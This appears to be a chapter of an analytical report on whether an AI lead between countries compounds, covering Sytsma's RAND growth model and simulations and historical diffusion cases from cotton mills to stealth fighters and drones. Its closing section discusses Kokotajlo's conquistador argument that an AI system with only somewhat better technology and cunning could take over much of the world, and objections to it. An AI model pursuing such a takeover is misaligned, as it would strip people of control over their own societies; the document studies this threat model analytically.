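The four views disagree on five questions: whether a lead reinforces itself faster than copying erodes it, how fast rivals copy, whether leading firms stay ahead of other firms, how much of the gain reaches households, and whether leaders withhold a technology or let it spread. Sytsma's report for RAND addresses the first question with a mathematical model of two economies competing in AI. The follower can copy the leader, unlike in Davidson's simplest growth model, where each country grows independently.

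Sytsma asks when a lead becomes a *decisive economic advantage*, meaning one that keeps widening the gap in productivity and income until nothing the follower could realistically do would restore the balance in time to matter. The term adapts Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, but it describes the direction in which the gap is moving rather than its size, so a country that is barely ahead may have a decisive economic advantage, while a country ten times as rich as its rival doesn't if the gap is closing. The term also doesn't imply that the leader can force anyone to obey it.

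### Three gaps that feed one another

The model compares a leading bloc with a following one, and either can be a single country. The technology gap, x, is the difference in how good their AI and production methods are. The deployment gap, z, is the difference in how much work AI does in each economy. The hardware gap, h, is the difference in their chips, data centres and electricity. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means they are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

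The gaps matter because they determine income. In each bloc,

output per person = k^0.3 × (X × E)^0.7, where E = 1 + ηa.

Here k is capital per person, X is the quality of technology, and E is effective labour, which counts one human worker plus a number a of AI workers, each doing the work of η people. If investors respond quickly, k and output both rise in proportion to X × E, and the income gap, y, is then x + z. If investment is slow, the same advantages take longer to raise income.

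Three equations describe how the gaps change from year to year:

dx/dt = φ + λ₁x + β × min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ × max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μy + λ₃h

The technology gap depends on the leader's head start, on the gap itself and on what the leader learns by using AI more. The deployment gap widens when the leader has better technology, but a shortage of hardware limits this. The hardware gap widens when the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres. The model uses min(z, h) because a bloc can't learn from AI it lacks the chips to run.

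| Symbol | What it measures | Values tried |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Head start in technology, deployment and hardware, lasting 3 to 24 months | 0 to 1 |
| λ₁ | Technology self-feedback: negative if copying closes the gap, positive if better AI widens it | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ₂ | Deployment self-feedback | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ₃ | Hardware self-feedback | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the leader's technology gains from wider use | 0 to 1 |
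| ρ | How much better technology increases use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage limits use | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

Some of these ranges have a basis in history. The range for λ₂ comes from the spread of smartphones, and the range for μ runs from roughly today's spending on cloud computing to a mobilisation on the scale of a war. Sytsma acknowledges that there is no evidence for the ranges of β and ρ. Even the middle of the range for β, 0.5, is a strong effect. If the leader had twice as much effective labour as the follower, its technology would gain 41% a year on the follower's just from the extra practice.

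### The condition for a lead to fade

After the head start ends, φ, ξ and ψ are zero. If the leader also has plenty of hardware, two equations are left:

dx/dt = λ₁x + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ₂z

In the long run both gaps grow or shrink at the same rate, r. That means (r − λ₁)x = βz and (r − λ₂)z = ρx. Multiplying the two together and cancelling x and z gives

(r − λ₁)(r − λ₂) = βρ, or r² − (λ₁ + λ₂)r + (λ₁λ₂ − βρ) = 0.

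This has two solutions for r, which add up to λ₁ + λ₂ and multiply to λ₁λ₂ − βρ. The lead is sure to fade only if both are negative, so their sum must be negative and their product positive:

λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ.

For a lead to shrink, the two self-feedbacks must together act to close the gaps, and their product must exceed the product of the cross-feedbacks. A lead can therefore grow even while the follower is copying the technology and catching up in its use. It grows if use improves the technology, and better technology increases use, faster than the follower can catch up in both.

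Sytsma illustrates the model with several settings, which are examples rather than forecasts. In three of them, λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, so the long-run growth rate is λ₁ + √(βρ).

| Setting | λ₁ and λ₂ | β | ρ | λ₁λ₂ | βρ | Growth of the gap per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0625 | 0.005 | −18% |
| Development flywheel | −0.20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.81 | +70% |
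| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0225 | 0.08 | +13% |

In the "scaling wall" setting, AI stops improving much with use, and the gap halves about every four years. In the "development flywheel" setting, copying alone would shrink the technology gap by about a fifth each year, but the leader learns so much from using AI that the gap doubles in a year. In the "stable gap" setting, the gap would instead double about every five years if hardware were plentiful.

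### When hardware runs short

Hardware does not stay plentiful in the last two settings. If the flywheel's deployment gap grew by 70% a year, its hardware gap would settle at only about a fifth of that size, and the leader would want to run far more AI than it had chips for. Learning then depends on the hardware gap, and with fast investment the income gap becomes x + h:

dx/dt = λ₁x + βh

dh/dt = μx + (λ₃ + μ)h

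These have the same form as the earlier pair, with μ in place of ρ and λ₃ + μ in place of λ₂. The lead therefore fades if

λ₁ + λ₃ + μ < 0 and λ₁(λ₃ + μ) > βμ.

| Setting | λ₃ | μ | λ₁(λ₃ + μ) | βμ | Growth of the gap per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.0005 | −22% |
| Development flywheel | −0.20 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.09 | +15% |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.01 | −2% |

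The shortage slows the flywheel from 70% to 15% a year. The lead is then squared every four and a half years, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold, then sixteenfold, and reaches 256-fold in less than 14 years. The leader now pulls ahead because it earns more, buys more chips with the money, and learns from running more AI. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat because the shortage that slows the leader also keeps the follower out.

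In the "stable gap" setting, scarce hardware makes the gap shrink instead of grow, but so slowly that it takes about 32 years to halve. The setting is also close to the boundary between shrinking and growing. If β and μ were both a fifth higher, the two products would be 0.0135 and 0.0144, and the gap would grow by less than half a percent a year. People living through either case would notice little difference.

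Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts American AI computing power at about nine times China's and regards this, rather than a few months of research, as America's real edge. That is more than the largest hardware head start in the simulations, which is about sevenfold before any feedback. In the model, hardware would hold back an American lead only once the deployment gap exceeded ninefold. But a model built from ratios cannot represent a shortage that affects both sides equally, as a worldwide chip shortage might.

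### What happened in 4,000 simulations

Nobody knows the right values for some of the model's coefficients, so Sytsma ran it 4,000 times, drawing each uncertain coefficient independently and uniformly from its range. Each run simulated 20 years. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment was either fast or slow. Sytsma counted a hundredfold income gap as an extreme outcome. For a gap that large to open from equality in 20 years, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's.

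| Head start | Investment | Lead fades | Lead grows, but gap stays below 100 times | Gap reaches 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

About a fifth of runs converged, whatever the length of the head start. A longer head start made the gaps bigger but hardly changed how often they grew, because the conditions for fading in the equations depend only on the feedbacks. The head start sets the size of the gap when the feedbacks take over.

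More than a quarter of the runs fall in the middle column. They count as decisive economic advantages, even though after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's.

Technology self-feedback was positive in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Sytsma reports that these runs took a median of about 10 years to reach it, with some taking only three, while the other 82 took a median of about 14.5 years. In 80 of those 82, the leader pulled away by reinvesting in hardware. In the remaining two, it did so through the flywheel alone, which nearly always runs into a hardware shortage before the gap gets that large.

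The 96% figure somewhat overstates the role of self-improving AI. Sytsma put every run with a positive λ₁ in this group, even if λ₁ was tiny and the result came mostly from reinvestment.

### What the follower can do once it is behind

Sytsma also tested two policies for a follower that waits until the leader is five times as rich before trying to stop it. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains and slows its research. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets.

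| Policy | Strength | Prevented where technology improves itself | Prevented in other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Each percentage is the share of hundredfold gaps that a policy prevented within the 20 years. Where technology improved itself, even strong denial usually failed, and when it failed, it delayed the gap by little more than a year. Acting much earlier raised its success rate to about 25%.

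The policies fail partly because they are weak. Strong denial lowers λ₁ by only 0.06, so it can turn a positive λ₁ negative only if the value was below 0.06. Such values make up 12% of the positive range, close to the 11.5% of hundredfold gaps that the policy prevented. The prevented gaps need not all come from runs with those values, because a policy may also delay a gap past year 20. Other changes might affect λ₁ much more, for example if a follower could steal the leader's models.

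Sytsma concludes that when the follower acts may matter more than how forcefully it acts. The results support this better for the runs with self-improving technology than for the others, where stronger denial roughly tripled the success rate even at a late stage. Those other runs also fit poorly with the definition of a decisive economic advantage, since a leader five times as rich did not have a decisive advantage if the follower could still prevent more than nine in ten of the extreme outcomes.

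To restrict the leader's supplies, a follower would also need to control materials or machines that the leader could not quickly replace. Today the main country restricting chip exports is the leader, the United States.

### How much the range for technology self-feedback decides

The most serious weakness is the choice of values for λ₁. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive in about 62% of the runs. Since λ₂ is always negative, a positive λ₁ makes λ₁λ₂ negative and the second condition fails. The same happens when hardware is short. The runs with a positive λ₁ therefore diverge whatever the other coefficients are.

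λ₁ is also a net figure, which combines the speed at which better AI improves itself with the speed at which the follower copies it. A positive value means that feedback has already outrun copying within technology itself. For most runs, then, the input answers the question that the model was supposed to investigate.

The published counts allow a rough correction. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λ₁, and 1,942 of those, or 78%, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500, only 82 did, or about 5%, and 56% converged. A reader who thinks positive self-feedback less likely can weight the two groups differently:

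| Chance that λ₁ is positive | Lead fades | Gap reaches 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5%, as in the simulations | 21% | 51% |
| 25% | 42% | 24% |
| 10% | 51% | 13% |
| 0% | 56% | 5% |

Even the last row may be too favourable to the leader, because β and ρ have such wide ranges. When λ₁ and λ₂ are both negative, their product is at most 0.30 × 0.36, or 0.108. Two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 have a larger product about 65% of the time. With plentiful hardware, most runs would diverge even if the follower copied and caught up as fast as the ranges allow. The hardware shortage is the main reason so many runs converge.

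The upper limit of 0.50 comes from the calculation mentioned in the first section, which counts half of software progress and lets a quarter of any speed-up survive copying. Software progress is about 1.4 a year in logarithms, and Sytsma supposes that automating AI research would make it four times as fast, but only for the leader:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 = 0.525.

This figure is how much the technology gap would grow each year. But in the model λ₁ multiplies the gap, x, so the model matches the calculation only when x is 1, meaning that the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. With λ₁ at 0.50, the equation adds less than the calculation implies when the lead is small and far more when it is large. If the leader's technology were a hundred times as good, self-feedback alone would be increasing that ratio at a rate of tenfold a year, which helps explain why so many runs reach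 extreme gaps.

There is some evidence on whether λ₁ is positive today. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI would keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in computing power or staff. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On their estimates, the condition is

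return to research × extra research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, so each point must raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or 15%. The highest estimate of the actual effect comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since coding agents arrived in early 2025, so this works out to 9% per point (the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely too high.

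The test is relevant to λ₁ because the gap between two countries with equal resources that never copied each other would grow only if better AI improved faster than worse AI. At 9%, better AI would not improve faster, and copying would shrink the gap further, so λ₁ was probably negative over that period. But 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing used by AI for coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. They also point out that AI might speed up easily checked research on algorithms without improving as quickly at most other work. A large lead in software could then leave only a small gap in income.

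### If followers catch up faster from further behind

The model holds λ₁ constant, so it leaves out the possibility that followers catch up faster when they are far behind. Suppose instead that λ₁ starts at 0.10 but falls by 0.05 for every unit of the gap. If we ignore deployment, the gap stops growing when x reaches 2, where the leader's technology is about seven times as good as the followers'. Sytsma acknowledges that a change of this kind would make divergence less common and lead to a very large but finite gap instead of one that grows forever. Bostrom's cycling analogy gives a reason to doubt that catching up always works this way, because a cyclist who falls too far behind loses the shelter of the rider ahead.

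A lead can also level off without this assumption. In a model by the economist Li Gan, the leader moves forward at a steady speed v, the follower's own research moves it forward at speed a, and copying closes a fixed share δ of the gap G each month:

dG/dt = v − a − δG, so the gap settles at (v − a) / δ.

Suppose the leader advances by 5 units a month, the follower's own research adds 1, and copying closes a tenth of the gap each month (δ = 0.1). The gap settles at 40 units, or eight months of the leader's progress. If the leader doubles its speed to 10, the gap rises to 90 units, or nine months of progress at the new speed. At any steady speed, the leader settles no more than 1/δ, or ten months, ahead.

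The result changes if being ahead makes the leader faster. If each unit of the gap adds k to the leader's speed, the last term becomes (k − δ)G, and the gap grows without limit when k is larger than δ. Sytsma's λ₁ has the same role as k − δ, so its sign determines whether the gap grows without limit.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a δ of 10.6% a month, at which copying alone would halve a gap in six and a half months. The fastest copying in the RAND simulations takes more than two years to halve a gap. But Gan chose the figure to fit a scenario in which a follower six months behind needs a year to catch a leader that has stopped, so it is not a measurement. Evidence on actual lags in AI, covered in a later section, is a better guide. In the full version of this model, AI also makes research up to ten times as fast, so the leader's speed is not steady.

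### If AI cannot replace everyone

Sytsma assumes that AI can do any job a person can, so more AI labour always adds to output and people never become a bottleneck. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption by using an elasticity of substitution σ between human and AI labour, and finds that a decisive economic advantage is still possible.

The appendix concentrates on cases where σ is above 1, so that AI can replace people fairly easily. Suppose the leader has AI equal to 200 workers for each person and the follower has 100. With perfect substitution, the leader has 1.99 times as much effective labour. With a σ of 2, it has 1.9 times as much, so assuming perfect substitution makes little difference. But with a σ of 0.5, where some essential work still needs people, the leader's advantage is only 0.5%. In that case, once both sides had plenty of AI, even a large difference in how much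 they used would barely affect their incomes.

Such a bottleneck would break the flywheel but not necessarily the self-feedback in technology. In the model, better technology makes both people and AI more productive, so the leader could still pull away if it kept improving its technology faster than the follower could copy it. The model also leaves out failures of control by assuming that AI reliably does what its owners want.

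### Households inside the two blocs

The model has no households. It produces a ratio between two average incomes, so a hundredfold gap could mean that the follower's people had become poorer, or that they were twice as rich as before and the leader's people were 200 times as rich. The model also has only one product, which the blocs don't trade, so people in the following bloc can't buy cheap goods or AI services from the leader. Sytsma notes that such trade might benefit both sides, but might also give the follower less reason to develop its own AI.

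Within each bloc, 70% of income goes to labour, but "labour" includes AI. If AI does the work of 99 people for every human worker, humans receive a hundredth of that 70%, or 0.7% of national income. The rest of the 70% goes to whoever owns the AI, and Sytsma leaves open who that would be.

The production function determines how wages respond. With fast investment, output per person is proportional to X × E, but a person's wage is proportional to X alone, because investment equips each additional AI worker with capital and that worker competes with people for the same jobs. Better technology therefore raises wages, but using more AI does not. If a hundredfold income gap came from technology four times as good and 25 times as much effective labour, wages in the leading bloc would be only four times those in the following bloc. People would benefit from the other factor of 25 only as owners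 of AI and other capital, or through taxes and public spending.

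## How long past leads between states lasted, and what ended them

In Sytsma's model, whether a lead shrinks or grows depends largely on how fast the follower can copy. That speed has varied widely in the past. Imperial Germany matched a revolutionary British battleship within five years, but China had still not matched an American stealth fighter after twenty years of trying.

The delays below are approximate, because a follower may build one working copy long before it can do everything the leader does.

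| Technology | Leader | Follower | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water-powered cotton spinning | Britain, 1771 | United States, 1790 (first successful mill) | 19 years |
| Efficient mechanised cotton mills | Britain, 1771 | Japan, by 1910 | Up to 140 years |
| All-big-gun battleship | Britain, 1906 | Germany, about 1909 to 1911 | 3 to 5 years |
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 (first test) | 4 years |
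| Stealth fighter of the F-22's generation | United States, 2005 | China, 2017 (with a weaker aircraft) | More than 12 years |

### Britain's spinning machines

Richard Arkwright's mill at Cromford in Derbyshire began spinning cotton by water power in 1771. Three years later, according to the BBC's *Industrial espionage*, Parliament forbade textile workers to travel to America and banned the export of textile machines and plans. Later laws included an Irish act of 1785, under which anyone who tempted a textile worker to emigrate faced a £500 fine and a year in prison.

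Samuel Slater got around the law by memorizing the plans. He had served an apprenticeship in a Derbyshire mill owned by Arkwright's former partner, and he sailed for America in 1789. In Pawtucket, Rhode Island, the merchant Moses Brown had spinning machines of Arkwright's type but could not get them to work properly. Slater rebuilt them, and the mill was producing yarn by the end of 1790. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* notes that buying British machinery or learning the designs was often not enough, so foreign companies also wanted experienced British engineers.

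The government could not stop the machines from leaving either. Jeremy, in *Damming the Flood*, used Board of Trade records to show how the policy became contradictory and impossible to enforce. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a summary of Jeremy's research, describes smugglers who loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could even buy insurance.

Parliament let craftsmen emigrate freely from 1824 but kept some control over machinery exports until 1843. Between those dates, the mathematician Charles Babbage argued in *On the Exportation of Machinery* that the restrictions sacrificed the people who made machines to the people who used them, and had also kept workmen from earning higher wages abroad. Mill owners' protection therefore came partly at the expense of British craftsmen.

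Britain remained the world's largest exporter of cotton cloth until Japan overtook it in the 1930s, long after other countries had learned its secrets. Cheap British goods may have discouraged imitators more than the law did. France and Belgium, which the Napoleonic Wars had cut off from British cotton, still had larger spinning industries in 1850 than continental countries without this protection. Leading in cotton may not have done much for Britain's wider power, which Ding credits to the broad use of iron and machinery.

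### Japan's translated books

Japan began much later than the United States. It opened to foreign trade in the 1850s and a reforming government took power in 1868, but in 1883 primary products still made up 80% of its exports. By 1896, the share of manufactured goods had tripled to about 60%.

In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) attribute the delay partly to language. They searched library catalogues in 33 languages and found that in 1870, 84% of all technical books were in English, French, German or Italian. Someone who read only Arabic could choose from 71 technical books, and someone who read only Japanese did not have many more. Western books were hard to translate into Japanese because it had no words for many of the machines and processes. The Japanese government produced a large dictionary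 of technical terms and paid for translations, and 74% of the translators were government employees. By 1890, only English and French had more technical books than Japanese.

To test whether the books mattered, Juhász and colleagues measured how much each industry stood to gain from British technology. They compared the words in an industry's English manuals with the words in British patents from 1780 to 1852, using *cosine similarity*:

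similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

a₁ is how often the first word appears in the manuals, b₁ is how often it appears in the patents, and so on for every other word. The result is 1 if the manuals and patents contain the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common. If "spindle" and "steam" were the only words, and they appeared three and four times in the manuals but four and three times in the patents, the similarity would be 24/25, or 0.96. Textiles scored high and charcoal-making scored low.

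In Japan, an industry that scored one standard deviation higher had export growth that was 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity growth that was 1.2 points faster. At that pace, its exports would roughly triple in ten years relative to the lower-scoring industry's. The link appeared in Japan only from the 1890s, after the books were available. Regions that spoke one of the four well-supplied languages had a similar but weaker link, and other regions on average had none.

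The timing and the comparison between industries make this much better evidence than Japan's success alone. It still rests on one country that changed very suddenly, so some other Japanese reform of the 1880s might have favoured the same industries. Juhász and colleagues conclude that access to technical knowledge was probably necessary but not sufficient. Japanese mills also bought machines from Lancashire, which British manufacturers could by then export legally. By 1910, according to figures Juhász and colleagues cite, Japan's textile mills produced 96% as much per unit of capital as Britain's, and its weaving mills 98%. The figures for China were 79% for textile mills and 66% for weaving mills.

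The age of the technology partly explains why Slater's experience suggests that copying requires people, while Japan's suggests that much can be learned from books. In 1790 the know-how of cotton spinning was mostly in the heads of people who had worked in the mills. By 1851 an American manual covered everything from the dimensions of the building to the maintenance of each machine. As a technology matures, people can write down what was once tacit knowledge, and a country that arrives late can then learn much of it from books, provided that someone translates them.

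### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. Brow (2017) compares this lead with those in early-warning radar and stealth aircraft, and considers it relatively short, in *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, a thesis for the US Air Force's school of strategy. Brow points out that using a technology shows every other country that it is possible. After Hiroshima, Soviet leaders knew that an atomic bomb would work.

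The Soviet Union also had good spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave it a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. But it still had to make its own plutonium, which meant finding uranium ore, building a reactor and learning to separate plutonium from the spent fuel. It did this quickly because it had capable physicists and a government that gave the project whatever it needed.

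The monopoly did not let the United States impose its will. In June 1948, when only the Americans had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union cut off road and rail access to West Berlin. The United States answered with an airlift of food and coal. The bomb may have deterred Stalin from starting a war, but there is no way to confirm this.

The bomb gave so little leverage partly because the United States could not build enough of them before its monopoly ended. It had 13 in the middle of 1947 and about 50 a year later. Slow propeller-driven bombers would have had to carry them past Soviet jet fighters. The bombs could have destroyed several cities, but the Soviet Union had recently survived the loss of more than 20 million people and still had a very large army in Europe. By 1954 the American arsenal had grown to more than 1,500 weapons, but the Soviet Union had been a nuclear power for five years.

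In the late 1940s, some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. The United States chose not to try this, but it might have been more tempted if it had had its 1954 arsenal and no nuclear rival.

The Soviet Union had a bomb after four years, but the United States had more nuclear weapons until the late 1970s. This lead in numbers mattered less and less for deterrence once each side could destroy the other's cities.

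An AI developer can copy a trained model in hours and run as many copies as its existing chips allow, whereas building a large nuclear arsenal took nine years after the first bomb. A four-year monopoly on a powerful AI system might therefore be worth much more than the four-year monopoly on the bomb was.

### Why stolen designs did not give China the F-22

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that advanced weapons have become much harder to copy since the early twentieth century. Their first case is HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain commissioned in 1906. It was so much faster and better armed than earlier battleships that it made them all obsolete, including Britain's own.

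Germany was poorly placed to respond. It had been building modern warships for little more than a decade. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the navy, had obstructed research into turbines because he feared that more expensive ships would lose him political support. German shipyards had known about the all-big-gun design since 1903 but kept designing old-fashioned ships until late 1905.

Even so, Germany caught up in three to five years, largely by using civilian industries it already had. The steelmaker Krupp made six-inch armour that protected about as well as eight-inch British armour, and the chemical industry made better propellants for German guns. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets.

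China began work on a fifth-generation fighter in the late 1990s with much more foreign help. In 2007, 2009 and 2011, Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs for stealth fighters. China also acquired an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had come down in Serbia in 1999. Russian and Israeli experts had also shared some of their know-how.

China's J-20 entered service in 2017, 12 years after the F-22, and Gilli and Gilli judged it clearly inferior. It was easier to detect from the side and rear, and it lacked a good engine. China spent about $22 billion on developing combat aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015, but three of the four J-20s that performed at a Chinese air show in 2018 had Russian engines. At one point the Chinese engines in an older fighter, copied from a Russian design, reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours,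 compared with 400 hours for the original.

Gilli and Gilli blame complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and has about 300,000 today. With n parts, the number of pairs that might interfere with each other is

n(n − 1) / 2.

There are 44,850 possible pairs among 300 parts, and about 45 billion among 300,000. The parts in most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs that do interact, and a blueprint does not record everything they learned.

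The parts must also be extremely reliable. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli note that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. If an aircraft had 1,000 essential parts and each worked 99.9% of the time, all would work at once only 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A country that makes every part nearly as well as the leader may therefore still build a much worse aircraft.

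Much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, and Gilli and Gilli quote a remark by the former defence secretary Ashton Carter and co-authors that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". No one has more than a small part of that knowledge. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, a later American stealth fighter, so a defector or a kidnapped engineer could tell a rival only a little. Even three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's ability to hide from radar.

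Even the country that invented something can lose the ability to make it. The United States spent ten years and about $90 million relearning how to produce Fogbank, a secret material in its nuclear warheads, because most of the people who had made it in the 1980s had retired or left.

Copying saved China only a modest amount. Gilli and Gilli put the cost of a J-20 at $100 million to $120 million, compared with $143 million for an F-22. They describe the saving as 14 to 20%, but these prices imply 16 to 30%, and the J-20 was less capable than the F-22.

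In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), Robert Farley objects to comparing the *Dreadnought* with stealth technology. The ship combined technologies that several countries already had, so it may have been unusually easy to copy. He also points out that China has copied American precision-guided weapons more successfully than stealth.

Germany in 1906 was one of the world's great industrial economies, while China in the late 1990s was still poor and had built only old Soviet designs. Perhaps China was slow because it started so far behind, not because fighters had become so complex. But Japan's experience suggests that complexity mattered too. Japan was rich and technically advanced, and it had American help developing its F-2 fighter, yet the plane was no better than the American F-16 it was based on and cost at least twice as much.

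The evidence in Gilli and Gilli's article ends in early 2019. China has since fitted the J-20 with its own engines and built it in large numbers, and in December 2024 two new Chinese stealth designs appeared in flight. This progress suggests that the long American lead in stealth fighters was not permanent.

### Cheap drones

In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, June 2026), Scharre argues that the United States should not expect another lead like the one it had in stealth, because cheap drones and AI are spreading too quickly for any country to keep them to itself. Iran supplied thousands of drones to Russia, which then built tens of thousands more from Iranian designs. Ukraine makes four million drones a year. Although it has hardly any navy, it has used drone boats and missiles to sink 13 ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet.

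Small drones spread quickly because most of their technology comes from hobby aircraft. Anyone can buy the parts, and a failed drone costs little. CNAS (2026), from a Washington research institute, describes soldiers steering commercial drones with a $500 payload into $5 million tanks.

A war between the United States and Iran from February to April 2026 provides a recent test. American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes. Iran fired over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region and destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft. It still controlled the Strait of Hormuz when Scharre wrote.

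This is weaker evidence about drones than it appears, because missiles caused the most expensive losses Scharre lists, a $300 million radar aircraft and five refuelling aircraft. The United States also dominated the air with costly aircraft that few countries can build, so it still had its old lead even though it had a new weakness.

Drones made defence very expensive. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million and an Iranian Shahed drone about $35,000, so shooting down a Shahed with a Patriot cost the defender more than 100 times as much as the attacker. But this need not last, because the United States also has a drone interceptor called Merops that costs about $15,000. That is less than half the price of the Shahed, although some estimates put the Shahed at only $7,000.

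The spread of drones has most helped countries that can manufacture them cheaply and quickly, which the United States cannot. The Chinese company DJI dominates the hobby market, and many American-made drones still use Chinese parts. A Pentagon programme announced in 2023 aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems but delivered only hundreds. According to Scharre, the US Army was acquiring 50,000 small drones, about 1% of what Ukraine produces in a year.

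Iran captured an American stealth drone in 2011 and displayed what it said was a copy, but Gilli and Gilli wrote in War on the Rocks that they had found no evidence Iran had copied more than the frame.

Scharre expects AI to spread as cheap drones have, because companies develop it for commercial customers worldwide and rivals can use its answers to train their own models. He therefore thinks the important question for a military is how quickly it can put AI to use. The history of early-warning radar partly supports this view. Heinrich Hertz discovered in Germany in the 1880s that radio waves could be reflected, and a German inventor demonstrated the first practical radar in 1904. But in 1940 it was Britain that had connected its radar stations to control rooms that could direct fighters to approaching bombers.

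Gilli and Gilli expected AI to be hard to use in weapons, because a country would need long experience to combine it with everything else. This is largely compatible with Scharre's view, since a model might spread in months while weapons that use it well take decades. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Michael Horowitz objects to asking whether AI will be the next stealth bomber or nuclear weapon, because it is a general-purpose technology, not a single weapon.

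### Conquest before the technology could spread

A short lead may be enough if the leader can win before anyone copies its advantage. Kokotajlo uses three sixteenth-century conquests to argue this in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and by August 1521 he had taken the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán. Francisco Pizarro set out to conquer the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He invited the emperor to a meeting, took him hostage and ruled through him. Afonso de Albuquerque had seized several Indian Ocean ports for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, though some of his opponents had more cannons than he did.

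Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone can explain the European conquests. If Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. The Europeans also had experience, since Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands and Portugal had spent a century seizing ports around Africa. They knew how to exploit divisions among people who had never met anyone like them. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI system could take over much of the world with technology and cunning only somewhat better than its opponents'.

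One reader objected that disease was the main cause of these conquests. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did, killed the emperor and his heir, and led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. In Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases, Europeans conquered little until the late nineteenth century, even though many African states had no better technology than the Incas. Kokotajlo at first added the caveat that such conquests might happen only "in times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew it after reading three long histories, and said in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his opinion had not changed.

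His best reply is that disease played no part in Portugal's success. But Afonso conquered much less than the other two. He took ports rather than empires, and because he failed to capture Aden in 1513, Portugal never managed to close the Red Sea to rival traders. Without an epidemic, the same kind of advantage won Portugal a valuable trading network on the edge of much larger states.

Cortés's reliance on local allies is a further difficulty. He attacked Tenochtitlán with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of his army. His most important allies, the Tlaxcalans, had their own reasons for fighting the Aztecs and might reasonably have thought they were using him. Kokotajlo sees the alliances as part of the Spaniards' skill, and the Spaniards did prevail and later break their treaties. But they needed many local people who already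 wanted to overthrow their rulers.

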